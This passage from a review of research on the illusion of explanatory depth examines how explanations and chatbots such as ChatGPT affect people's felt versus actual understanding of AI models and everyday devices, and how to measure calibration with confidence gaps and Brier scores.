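On the other view, felt understanding is a poor reason to trust a system, because an explanation can increase it without showing whether the system works. The seller of a bad mole-checking app can explain it as clearly as the seller of a good one. People who feel they understand the app may also be less likely to ask the more useful question of how many cancers it misses.

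The same explanation could support either view, depending on how accurate the system is. Suppose it makes people accept 70 per cent of an AI's answers instead of 50 per cent, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, then for every 100 answers people accept 18 more right ones and two more wrong ones. If it is right only half the time, they accept ten more of each. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose answers so that half were wrong, which makes extra trust look more dangerous than it would with a more accurate system. Cadario and colleagues asked about a service in general, so participants had no wrong answers to accept.

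Even with the accurate AI, whether extra trust helps depends on what people would otherwise do. If everyone who rejects the app's verdict sees a dermatologist who is right 95 times in 100, they would be better off rejecting it, at least if cost and waiting times don't matter. If they would otherwise do nothing about the mole, even a mediocre app might help. The kind of mistake also matters, since wrongly accepting "low risk" can delay treatment for cancer, while wrongly accepting "high risk" usually means an unnecessary appointment.

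An experiment could separate the two views by using a good mole app and a bad one. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of the apps, with or without an explanation, and have them decide whether to follow its verdict on a series of moles with known diagnoses. If the explanation made people follow the good app more and the bad app less, it would be giving them useful information. If it made them follow both apps more, by about the same amount, it would merely be persuading them, which would help only people with the good app.

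The participants should also predict each app's verdicts on new moles. Researchers could then see whether people who felt they understood an app but couldn't predict its verdicts relied on it as much as people who could predict them. If they did, trust would follow felt understanding, whether or not people had learned anything about the app.

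## Asking people to explain the model in their own words

People who overrate their understanding of an AI model might become more careful with it if they tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil used written explanations to reveal the illusion, but the same exercise could also reduce it, and a company could easily add it to the training for a product. But a lower self-rating helps only if people then use the model more sensibly or go on to learn how it works.

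### Students who explained ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) tried verbalisation as a way to discourage cheating. In April and May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out, they recruited university and high school students who weren't majoring in computer science. The 170 students in the analysis had an average age of 21, and most were of Arab descent.

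After Rozenblit and Keil's training on the rating scale, the students rated three things from 1 to 7: how well they understood how ChatGPT works, how likely they were to submit ready-made text from it in an assignment, and how morally acceptable it was to use such text. Then 80 of them explained, step by step, how ChatGPT produces its responses. The other 90 read a warning, adapted from one a Dutch university had sent its students, that using such text was fraud, that the text might rest on unreliable or non-existent sources, and that software would probably detect it. Everyone then repeated the three ratings.

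| What students rated | Average before | After explaining ChatGPT | After reading the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding | 4.17 | fell | rose |
| Likelihood of submitting its text | 2.90 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Moral acceptability | 3.18 | no significant change | no significant change |

The published test statistics imply that the fall in felt understanding was about 0.44 standard deviations of students' individual changes, and the rise about 0.27. Some of the fall may have come from rating twice, as in Meyers and colleagues' copying groups. The warning was not a neutral task, so Elsayed and Verheyen had no comparable group.

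The wording of the task may also have lowered ratings. Students were told to consider how ChatGPT selects, verifies and words its information, but the ChatGPT of early 2023 generated text piece by piece and had no separate step for checking facts. A student could therefore have felt ignorant for failing to describe a step that didn't exist.

About 36 per cent of the students' explanations covered what ChatGPT can do or how to use it, such as "I ask it questions and it answers me", rather than how it works. Elsayed and Verheyen had excluded students who wrote nonsense or nothing, so a sample that included them would probably have done worse.

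The rise after the warning surprised the researchers, since the warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works. They suggest that students thought they were supposed to understand more after reading it, or took "understand" so loosely that any information about ChatGPT would count. But a student who hadn't known that ChatGPT can invent sources learned something true from the warning. Nobody took a test of actual understanding, so we can't tell how much of the rise was unjustified.

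At the start, students who felt they understood ChatGPT better also said they were more likely to submit its text (a correlation of 0.40). If feeling that they understood it made them more willing, they should have become less willing when that feeling weakened. They didn't, and students whose sense of understanding fell further were no more likely to change their minds about using the text. Perhaps students who use ChatGPT a lot come to feel that they understand it. Or, as Elsayed and Verheyen suggest, students may not care how it works as long as it is useful.

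This is only weak evidence about ChatGPT use in general. The question was about submitting ready-made text, which few students admitted they would do, so the ratings had little room to fall. A student who now doubts that she understands ChatGPT might check its claims more often, and the study wouldn't have detected that.

Elsayed and Verheyen advise universities to appeal to students' values instead. Among students who read the warning, a one-point change in moral acceptability went with a change of about 0.8 points in likelihood of use. But the warning mentioned fraud and still didn't change the average moral rating, so it's unclear what kind of appeal would work.

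### Whether explaining a policy changes opinions

The hope that explaining something would change more than people's ratings of their own understanding came partly from research on politics. In the first experiment of *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and sanctions on Iran. Each then explained how two of the policies work, and the average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

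The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the midpoint of another seven-point scale, so extremity could range from 0 to 3. Among people who gave their opinions before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after a poor explanation, so a separate group gave opinions only after explaining, and its average was 1.19.

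In the second experiment, 47 people explained policies and 65 listed reasons for their opinions. According to the paper's abstract, listing reasons affected neither felt understanding nor the extremity of opinions. The detailed results show that felt understanding did fall slightly in that group, mostly because of people who couldn't think of a reason. Their opinions didn't change. The difference between the two groups' changes in extremity was borderline. The paper gives *p* < 0.05, but the printed test statistic corresponds to a *p* of about 0.051.

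In the third experiment, 92 people explained a policy or listed reasons, then decided what to do with a 20-cent bonus, which they could donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among those with the strongest initial opinions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Since everyone did one task or the other, this may be because listing reasons encouraged donations, not because explaining discouraged them.

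*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two repeats of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. People rated their understanding lower after explaining the policies, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) didn't reproduce the moderation either. According to a replication database from FORRT, an open-science group, people in that study took more extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words.

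Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, and Marc-Lluís Vives proposed in 2022 that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions only when those opinions depend on what the policy would achieve. In their study, explaining made opinions less extreme for two policies that people judge mainly by results, cancelling student debt and capping the price of medicines. It did not do so for two that touch on values people won't trade away, stricter background checks for gun buyers and stricter conditions for citizenship. They suggest that Crawford and Ruscio failed to replicate the original result because opinions on the same policies had hardened over the eight years between the studies.

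That is plausible, but they offered it after the failed replication, so it needs a fresh test. Crawford and Ruscio's results and the ChatGPT study both suggest that people can discover they don't understand something without this having much effect on what they think or do about it.

People who find they can't explain something may be right not to change their minds about it. In *Too humble for words*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2023) argues that people are right to base their views on complex policies on expert testimony rather than on their own understanding of how the policies work. Very few people who support vaccination could explain in any depth how vaccines work, and discovering that they can't gives them no reason to doubt vaccines. Similarly, a patient who can't explain a mole-checking app can still have good reason to follow its advice if dermatologists have tested it on thousands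 of moles. Trying to explain the app should make her less confident that she understands it, but not necessarily less confident in its advice.

### What makes an explanation lower ratings

The contrast with listing reasons suggests that people notice a missing step only when they have to explain how each step causes the next.

The effort people put into explaining seems to matter too. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* cites a 2016 study by Johnson, Murphy and Messer in which people only reflected on whether they could explain a device. Their ratings of their own understanding fell, but less than those of people who wrote the explanation out. Reflection lowered ratings more for a complex device, such as a vacuum cleaner, than for a simple one, such as Velcro. In the loan study, ratings also fell more in the group that spent longer writing.

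In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh (2023) examined which features of an explanation go with a larger fall in people's ratings of their own understanding. At Lehigh University, 51 students each explained five devices, and their average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. The effect varied by device. For a car's ignition, 57 per cent of students lowered their rating and 4 per cent raised it, compared with 39 per cent and 31 per cent for a flush toilet.

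Afterwards, the students judged how complete and how accurate each of their explanations had been. Three things predicted a larger fall:

- The student thought she had given a smaller share of the possible information. Judging an explanation 20 percentage points less complete went with a further fall of about 0.46 points.
- She thought she had left out big, important parts. Missing small details made no significant difference.
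- The explanation contained fewer causal links, such as a hand squeezing the handles of a can opener. Five fewer links went with a further fall of about 0.3 points.

Students' judgments of how accurate their explanations were didn't predict the fall once these other measures were in the analysis. This suggests that people react to what is missing, not to what might be wrong, which would help explain why Lawson's participants hardly lowered their ratings after drawing faulty bicycles. However, students who thought an explanation was complete usually thought it was accurate too, so with only 51 people the analysis can't separate the two judgments very well.

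The direction of cause is also uncertain. Students judged the completeness of their explanations after re-rating their understanding, without looking back at what they wrote. A student who had just lowered her rating for zippers might have called her explanation incomplete for that reason. The number of causal links doesn't have this problem, because assistants counted them from the text, but it was the weakest of the three predictors and wasn't significant in the final analysis of a later, larger experiment.

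### A week later

In that later experiment, Wilson had 133 Lehigh students rate their understanding of twelve household devices and explain six of them, then return after seven to ten days. By then their ratings for the explained devices had risen a little but were still well below their initial level. In the second session, the students rated the same twelve devices and six new ones, such as a washing machine and a bicycle, and explained half of the old devices and half of the new ones.

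| Devices explained in the second session | Average before explaining | Average after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Also explained a week earlier | 3.13 | 2.93 |
| Rated but not explained a week earlier | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| New | 2.91 | 2.82 |

Students began the second session with similar ratings for all three kinds of device. Wilson concludes that their loss of confidence had spread to devices they hadn't seen in the first session, much as it spreads to unrelated topics within a single session. But no other group rated the new devices without attending the first session, so students might have rated air conditioners and humidifiers low anyway.

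Wilson also takes the lasting fall in ratings as evidence that people weren't just giving less extreme answers the second time. But someone who chose a more cautious rating only because they were asked twice could easily stick to it a week later. A group that rated the devices in both sessions without explaining anything would have tested this properly.

Ratings rose most over the week for explanations that students had judged least complete, so the largest losses of confidence seem to have faded most. Explaining the same devices again lowered the students' ratings by another 0.2 points. This suggests that one such exercise in an AI product could have an effect for at least a week, and that repeating it would add a little.

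### A procedure for an AI product

Suppose a bank has a program that predicts each applicant's risk of default, and wants its loan officers to understand it. A written explanation alone won't reveal a confident mistake, so the bank could combine it with forward simulation, in this order:

1. **Predict.** The officer sees ten pairs of applications that differ in one or two entries. For each pair, she says whether the program gives the second applicant a higher risk, a lower risk or the same risk. She also says how sure she is, from 33 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent. She doesn't see the answers.
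2. **Explain.** She writes out how the program works.
3. **Test on new cases.** She predicts ten new pairs. The bank includes some for which a common mistake would give the wrong answer.
4. **See the results.** She sees her answers beside the program's, and her average confidence beside the percentage she got right.
5. **Revise.** She corrects her explanation, then predicts another ten pairs that she hasn't seen.

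The prompt for the written explanation could be:

> Explain how the program gets from a loan application to a risk. Say which entries it uses and whether each one raises or lowers the risk. Say when the effect of one entry depends on another. Don't describe how you use the program or whether you agree with it. Wherever you don't know what happens, write GAP.

The fourth sentence is there because so many students described using ChatGPT instead of explaining how it works. The instruction to write "GAP" comes from the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues.

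The Lehigh researchers counted causal links, but a score can also depend on whether each link is right. The officer gets one point for each correct link, loses one for each wrong link, and gets nothing for a gap, so admitting a gap scores better than filling it with a confident mistake. The bank can check a link by changing the entry it involves in several applications and seeing what the program does.

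For example, an officer writes that bad credit raises the risk, that self-employment raises the risk, and that she doesn't know what dependents do. In this program, self-employment raises the risk only for people with bad credit. She gets one point for credit, loses one for self-employment, and gets none for dependents, so her total is zero.

In one of the new pairs, both applicants have good credit, but one is salaried and the other is self-employed. She is 90 per cent sure that the self-employed applicant has the higher risk, but the program gives both a risk of 32 per cent. She can see from this result which sentence to correct. Once she adds "but only for people with bad credit", her total rises to two.

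The evidence for the steps comes from separate experiments, so how well they work together is partly a guess. There is good evidence that trying to explain something, including ChatGPT, lowers people's sense of how well they understand it. The online loan study supports showing people their results, since ratings fell mainly when people saw their scores. Wilson cites a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues that supports showing confidence and accuracy together. People who learned how well their confidence matched their accuracy became better calibrated, even on a different task, than people who learned only how accurate they had been.

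Officers predict first because, without a first score, the bank couldn't tell whether they had learned anything or had known it all along. They revise because a person who has just found a specific mistake is in a good position to correct it. The bank could check whether revising helps by having half its officers skip it and go straight to the last ten pairs.

### Less confidence or more understanding

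An officer can become well calibrated without learning anything about the program. These invented results show the difference:

| | Average confidence | Correct predictions | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both officers at the start | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Officer A at the end | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Officer B at the end | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Officer A now realizes how little she knows, which may stop her from defending a bad decision or misinforming an applicant. But only officer B can tell an applicant how to lower her risk. If a study measured only felt understanding, the exercise would count as a success for A and a failure for B.

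The studies of ChatGPT, policies and household devices measured only A's kind of improvement. Some trials from 2026 measured both sides, but they tested the effect of receiving explanations, not writing them. Hong and Roth's participants wrote a short reason for each prediction and still became much more confident with hardly any gain in accuracy. A one-line reason may be too easy to write to expose a gap in understanding. But everyone in that study wrote reasons, so it can't show whether writing them had any effect.

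Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that people can learn a model's behaviour. Their participants got more answers right when they could change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision. They learned from the algorithm's responses, which people don't see if they only write an explanation. Writing may still help if it makes people curious about what they couldn't explain. In the week between Wilson's two sessions, 22 of the 133 students looked up at least one of the devices, though some might have done so even without explaining anything.

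A student who gets stuck explaining how a zipper works can find a video about it in a minute. A loan officer usually has no similar way to find out how her bank's program works, unless the bank lets her try out applications and see what happens.

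## Chatbots that explain the everyday world

Someone who gets stuck explaining how a zipper works can also ask a chatbot, which will tell her clearly what the slider and the teeth do within seconds. She wants to understand the zipper, not the chatbot. Psychologists studied much the same situation years before ChatGPT, when people searched the internet for such explanations.

### Looking it up online

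In 2015 Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on how searching online affects people's view of their own knowledge. People who had searched for explanations rated themselves better able to explain unrelated things than people who hadn't. For example, someone might look up how a zipper works, then rate how well she could explain how tornadoes form. Reading about zippers would teach her nothing about tornadoes, so learning wouldn't explain a higher rating. Fisher describes this as an illusion in which people mistake information online for their own knowledge.

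Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that the researchers didn't collect people's explanations. So the people who searched may have overrated themselves, or the others may have underrated themselves.

Later results are mixed. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found in four experiments that people who searched for explanations were more confident than people who read the same explanations without searching. People who didn't search but saw a list of search results, with the usual snippets of text, before reading the explanations were as confident as those who had searched. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet’s knowledge for their own*, found that people who answered general knowledge questions with Google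 overestimated how much they would know without it.

But Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people view their own knowledge. In an earlier experiment by Pieschl with 184 people, those who used the internet gave better answers but also overestimated them more, and the effect didn't carry over to unrelated questions. People's tendency to overrate answers they have just looked up is therefore more certain than the spread of that confidence to unrelated topics, such as from zippers to tornadoes.

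Even that tendency may be small. Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write answers to questions such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Each person could browse the internet for one question and had to rely on memory for another. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and two raters scored the answers from 0 to 7 without knowing which ones had involved the internet. Before writing, people's confidence exceeded their scores by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. After writing, it exceeded them by 0.55 and 0.25.

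The differences are small (*d* = 0.19 and 0.16), and the published *p*-values of 0.031 and 0.035 come from one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The more usual two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.07. Mattes and Pieschl predicted the direction in advance, so the one-sided tests are defensible, but the evidence isn't strong.

The researchers also showed people the raters' scoring guide. An answer that listed parts without linking them earned 1, and one that showed how all the important parts depend on one another earned 7. With the guide, people's confidence matched their scores better. Everyone had already practised on two questions, which might explain some of the improvement, but the researchers report similar results when they compared separate groups. Some of the overestimation seems to occur because people have a lower standard for a good explanation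 than the researchers do, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found for zippers and pumps.

### The same text from ChatGPT or on a screen

The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested whether a chatbot's explanation enlarges the illusion. The researchers gave 102 university students four questions. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment and lists "How do zippers work?" as one of the questions.

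The researchers had ChatGPT-4.5 write a detailed explanation for each question, then randomly assigned the students to three groups. The GPT group asked a customized ChatGPT the questions, and it returned the prepared explanations. The no-GPT group read the same explanations on a screen and didn't know where they came from. The control group got no explanations.

Students then rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written. The illusion was the difference between the two ratings. Unlike Rozenblit and Keil's participants, students who received an explanation read it before giving their first rating, so they were judging what they had just read as well as what they already knew.

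| Group | What students received | Fall in ratings compared with the GPT group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Prepared explanations from ChatGPT | (largest fall) |
| No-GPT | The same explanations on a screen | 0.54 points smaller |
| Control | Nothing | 0.90 points smaller |

The comparison between the GPT and no-GPT groups is the most informative because the explanations were identical and both groups rated themselves twice. But with only about 34 students in each group, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

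The figures also imply that ratings fell about 0.36 points more in the no-GPT group than in the control group. With a similar standard error, that difference could easily be due to chance. So the experiment gives some evidence that asking a chatbot enlarges the illusion, but hardly any evidence that merely reading an explanation does.

People coded the quality of the students' explanations, and the researchers also measured each text's length, variety of vocabulary and semantic similarity, a computed estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. The GPT group's explanations were less accurate than the no-GPT group's and significantly shorter, according to Aslanov and Felmer.

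The accuracy result suggests two possible reasons why ratings fell further in the GPT group. The chatbot may have made students feel more capable, or it may have reduced what they learned without raising their confidence. Suppose the no-GPT group's average fell from 5 to 4. A fall from 5.5 to 4 in the GPT group would fit the first explanation. A fall from 5 to 3.5 would fit the second, because those students would have felt no more capable than the others at first, then written worse explanations and noticed. Students overestimated themselves in both cases, but the fall is 1.5 points either way, so its size can't show which explanation is right.

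The groups differed in more than whether they typed a question. The GPT students knew their explanations came from ChatGPT and may have read less carefully because of it. They also received fixed texts, whereas a student at home could ask why the teeth don't slip sideways. Asking such questions might expose a gap and fill it, but many students don't ask them. When 63 students aged 14 and 15 used ChatGPT to solve science problems, many struggled to ask clear questions and to tell when they needed to ask for more. *Overconfidence without Understanding* is still a preprint without formal peer review, and nobody appears to have repeated its experiment.

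### Lower confidence about new questions

Two experiments for a 2026 undergraduate thesis seem at first to show the opposite. The participants were 223 students at the University of New Hampshire and 290 people online. Some used ChatGPT to find answers to a set of questions, while others only thought about the answers. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to new, unrelated questions. The ChatGPT users rated themselves lower.

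This is the opposite of what Fisher, Goddu and Keil found for internet searches, but it doesn't contradict *Overconfidence without Understanding*, because the 102 students rated how well they could explain the things they had just asked about, while the New Hampshire participants rated how well they could explain other things. After a chat about zippers, a person could easily overrate her understanding of zippers and feel less sure about tornadoes.

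ChatGPT's answers may have raised people's standard for a good explanation. After reading several well-organized paragraphs, a person might realize that she couldn't explain tornadoes as well. The lower ratings could then be more accurate, but we would need to test people's explanations to find out. The comparison group may also have gained confidence from thinking about questions without writing anything down.

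*Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments that fit the New Hampshire results. Using a search engine to find information raised people's opinion of their own cognitive abilities, but using a digital agent didn't, and an agent with humanlike features may even have lowered it. The paper suggests that a conversation clarifies the boundary between one's own knowledge and someone else's. A chatbot often feels like another person who knows the answer, unlike a list of search results.

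If that is right, people should also be less likely to overrate their understanding of what a chatbot has just told them, yet the GPT group showed the largest illusion. Perhaps people remember that the explanation came from the chatbot but still think they have absorbed it.

### Overrating work done with AI help

People can also overestimate the quality of work they do with a chatbot. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems each from the American Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem. They estimated that they had got about 17 right, but the average was closer to 13.

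They still did about three points better than an earlier group who had taken the test without AI. In a second experiment, 452 people worked with or without AI and could earn a bonus for estimating their scores correctly. Again, the people with AI did better and overestimated their scores, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the overestimates.

Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated their performance the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts. People were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so doubt couldn't help them decide which answers to check. People with more technical knowledge of AI tended to be more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance.

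Dolan mentions the illusion of explanatory depth as a possible reason, because ChatGPT's fluent explanations may make people feel they have followed the logic. But most participants copied the questions into ChatGPT and accepted its answers with little challenge. Someone who does that and believes ChatGPT gets 17 out of 20 problems right will estimate her own score at 17, even if she knows she hasn't understood any of them. She would be misjudging ChatGPT's accuracy rather than her own understanding.

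Researchers could tell these mistakes apart by later giving people similar problems to solve without ChatGPT and asking them to predict their scores. People who had only trusted ChatGPT should expect to do badly, while those who thought they had learned the logic would expect to do well.

### Scientists who rely on AI

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists face the same risk. They say AI tools appeal to researchers by promising to make science more productive and more objective, but a researcher whose tool accurately predicts a phenomenon may overestimate how well she understands the phenomenon.

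They also warn that scientists may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools, and may treat a tool as having no point of view. If many scientists rely on the same few tools, they may not notice which questions everyone has stopped asking. Scientists could then produce more results but understand less.

This is an argument about what could happen, and neither students' explanations of zippers nor their exam scores can confirm it. Scientists have colleagues who check their work, and they can run experiments when they doubt a prediction. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of aircraft wings. The mathematical models work well, but the scientists who develop them admit that they don't understand the models well enough to explain them, so manufacturers also test their designs in wind tunnels.

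Shiffrin and colleagues still think the danger is real, because a satisfying explanation can make a scientist less inclined to look deeper. They point out, though, that incomplete explanations have led to many useful advances. For example, "Burning fossil fuels is changing the climate" is a shallow account of a complex process, but it gives people enough reason to develop other sources of energy.

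### When an explanation teaches

A chatbot's explanation of a zipper can also teach. A person can ask for it when she wants it and get it in words she can follow, and if she learns from it, she has good reason to feel more confident.

Experiments on internet searches suggest that the way people get an explanation affects how much they learn. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021), in *Information without knowledge*, found across five experiments that people who searched online learned less than people who received the same information. Eliseev (2022), in *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, also found that searching didn't help people learn, but it raised their confidence when it felt easy and lowered it when it felt difficult.

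ChatGPT usually makes finding an answer even easier. According to BGR's *We All Know ChatGPT Is Making People Dumber, And Now There's Proof*, a Wharton School study of more than 4,500 people found that those who used ChatGPT spent less time on a search task than those who used Google. The headline greatly overstates this result, because less effort on one task doesn't show that anyone has become less intelligent. Spending less time is a benefit if people learn as much, but it may help explain why the GPT group in *Overconfidence without Understanding* wrote poorer explanations than students who read the same text.

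How students use a chatbot's material seems to matter. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh's master's thesis at the University of Maryland, compared students who re-read passages with students who reviewed study guides written by ChatGPT. Some of the guides had blanks to fill in. Students who used these did better on test questions that matched the blanks, were less overconfident than the other students, and were better at telling which passages they had understood. Overall, however, students who used the AI-generated materials didn't score higher on the test than those who only re-read the passages.

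Filling in a blank makes students check whether they can reproduce what they have read. A student could get a similar benefit from an ordinary chatbot by asking it to hide its explanation of how a zipper works, writing her own, and comparing the two.

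## How to measure the gap between felt and actual understanding

Students who asked ChatGPT about zippers lowered their self-ratings more than students who read the same text, but the larger drop could mean either that they had first felt more capable or that they had learned less. Studies of how well people understand AI models have similar problems. The conclusions a study can support depend on what people rated, what the researchers tested, and whether anyone took the same test without seeing explanations.

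The table compares the designs of the main studies, and its last column lists which of these claims each design can test: (1) people overrate their understanding of a model, (2) explanations raise felt understanding, and (3) explanations don't raise actual understanding to match. A test can also show that a claim is false, as when Cheng and colleagues' bar chart raised scores but hardly changed ratings.

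| Study | What people rated | What researchers tested | Same test without explanations? | Claims the design can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and colleagues | Own understanding (1–7), confidence in each prediction (1–5) | 8 predictions | No | 1, and 2 weakly |
| John-Mathews | Three kinds of understanding (1–7) | 2 questions for each kind | Yes, a separate group | 2 and 3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Own understanding (1–7) | 12 questions | Yes, separate groups | 2 and 3 |
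| Wang and Yin | Own understanding | Questions about the model | Yes, a separate group | 2 and 3 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Confidence in each answer (0–100) | What explanations stated and left out | No | 1 |
| Hong and Roth | Confidence in each prediction (1–5) | Yes-or-no predictions | Yes, the same people earlier | 2 and 3, both weakly |
| Sieker and colleagues | The system's abilities (1–5) | Nothing, but the defect was known | No test | None directly |
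| Cadario and colleagues | Own understanding (1–7) | Nothing | No test | 2 |
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | Own understanding and trust (1–5) | Nothing | No test | 2, for text added to charts |
| Elsayed and Verheyen | Own understanding (1–7) | Nothing | No test | 1, weakly |

Only four of the ten designs measured both felt and actual understanding with and without explanations. Those four can't test the first claim properly, because their ratings and test scores are in different units. Xuan and colleagues had participants rate their confidence on a scale that can be compared with accuracy, but everyone in their study saw explanations.

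It also matters what the comparison group sees. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* sets out its comparison in symbols. A predictor P first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and a new input x′. The second time, P also sees the explanation e:

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)
second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

The groups being compared should differ only in the explanation they see. Cheng and colleagues' control group didn't see the applicants' profiles, so a fair test of their bar chart would compare people who see the profiles with the chart to people who see the same profiles without it.

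*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) urges researchers to describe their control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. *Features of Explainability* (2022) warns that some user studies of counterfactual explanations have no controls, and that many others have too few test items or participants to give confidence in their findings. Its own experiment measured prediction accuracy alongside ratings of trust and satisfaction. Neither rating measures felt understanding, since a person can be satisfied with an explanation without claiming to understand the model.

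### What each measure misses

The simplest measure of the illusion is how far a person's rating of their own understanding drops from first to last. It requires no test, so researchers can use it for things that are hard to test, such as government policies. But both ratings are opinions, and either can be wrong. If a loan officer lowers her rating from 6 to 4, the 4 may still be too high, or she may have overreacted to one poor explanation. If she fills a gap in her explanation with a mistake she believes, she may not lower her rating at all. Some of the drop may also come from being asked to rate twice.

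A more direct method is to ask how sure people are of each prediction, as a percentage, and then check the predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the scale should run from 50 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent (certain), because someone who is only 40 per cent sure of "yes" should answer "no". The gap is then:

average confidence − percentage correct

A positive gap means overconfidence. Suppose an officer makes ten yes-or-no predictions about the bank's model. She is 60 per cent sure of each and gets six right, so her gap is zero. With explanations, she is 80 per cent sure of each of ten similar predictions. If she still gets six right, her confidence has risen by 20 points with no rise in accuracy, which is inflation. If she gets eight right, her accuracy has risen by the same amount, so the added confidence is justified.

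| | Confidence | Correct | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60% | 6 of 10 | 0 points | 0.24 |
| With explanations, no learning | 80% | 6 of 10 | 20 points | 0.28 |
| With explanations, real learning | 80% | 8 of 10 | 0 points | 0.16 |

Researchers should report the gap both with and without explanations, not only the change between them. An officer who is 60 per cent sure of her answers without explanations but gets eight out of ten right is underconfident. If explanations make her 80 per cent sure and she still gets eight right, her confidence has risen without any learning. This meets the definition of inflation, but her confidence is now more accurate.

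The gap can also hide mistakes that cancel out. Suppose an officer is 90 per cent sure of each of five predictions and gets three right, then is 50 per cent sure of each of five more and gets four right. She is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the first five and underconfident by 30 on the others. Her average confidence is 70 per cent and she got seven out of ten right, so her overall gap is zero.

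The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, doesn't let such mistakes cancel. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where confidence is a fraction, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The scores in the table come from:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24
(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28
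(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

Someone who says "50 per cent" every time always scores 0.25, so the officer who became more confident without learning anything would have scored better by admitting she was guessing. The officer whose mistakes cancelled out scored 0.29. She would have scored 0.21 if she had been 70 per cent sure of all ten predictions.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honest reports of confidence. If an officer believes she has a 60 per cent chance of being right, she can expect a score of 0.24 if she says so, 0.25 if she says 50 per cent, and 0.28 if she says 80. Researchers can therefore pay a bonus for low scores without giving anyone a reason to overstate or understate their confidence.

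Its weakness is that it combines knowledge and calibration in one number. When a person is equally sure of every answer, and accuracy and the gap are fractions, the score is:

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + gap²

One part of a reader's Brier score depends on how much she gets right, and the other on how far her confidence is from her accuracy. If explanations raise her accuracy from six out of ten to eight, and her confidence from 60 to 95 per cent, her score improves from 0.24 to about 0.18, even though she has gone from well calibrated to overconfident by 15 points. Because the formula squares the gap, the score also doesn't show whether she was overconfident or underconfident.

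Researchers can also measure whether a person can tell her good predictions from her bad ones, which none of these figures shows. They subtract her average confidence in her wrong answers from her average confidence in her right ones. For example, two officers might each get six of ten predictions right with an average confidence of 80 per cent, which makes both overconfident by 20 points. If the first is 80 per cent sure of every answer, the difference is zero. If the second is 90 per cent sure of the right answers and 65 per cent sure of the wrong ones, the difference is 25 points, and only the second has a useful idea of which predictions to check.

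Xuan and colleagues found that people who answered correctly about what an explanation contained were more confident than people who answered incorrectly. The pattern reversed for statements about what the explanation left out. Cautious people may choose "cannot infer" more often and also report lower confidence in everything, so this comparison between people doesn't show that any one person was surer of her mistakes. To test that, researchers would need enough answers from each participant to compare her confidence in her right and wrong answers.

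The difference between someone's confidence when she is right and when she is wrong does not show how confident she is overall. If she is 100 per cent sure when right and 90 per cent sure when wrong, the difference is 10 points in the right direction, but she would still act on most of her mistakes.

### Why a rating can't be subtracted from a score

A rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't mean a person expects to get six sevenths of the questions right, and the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same increase in understanding as the step from 2 to 3. John-Mathews's Shapley chart made people half a point more confident that they could change the outcome but hardly raised their scores, which looks like inflated confidence. But if the scores had risen by 0.3 questions, nobody could have said whether that matched the rise in ratings.

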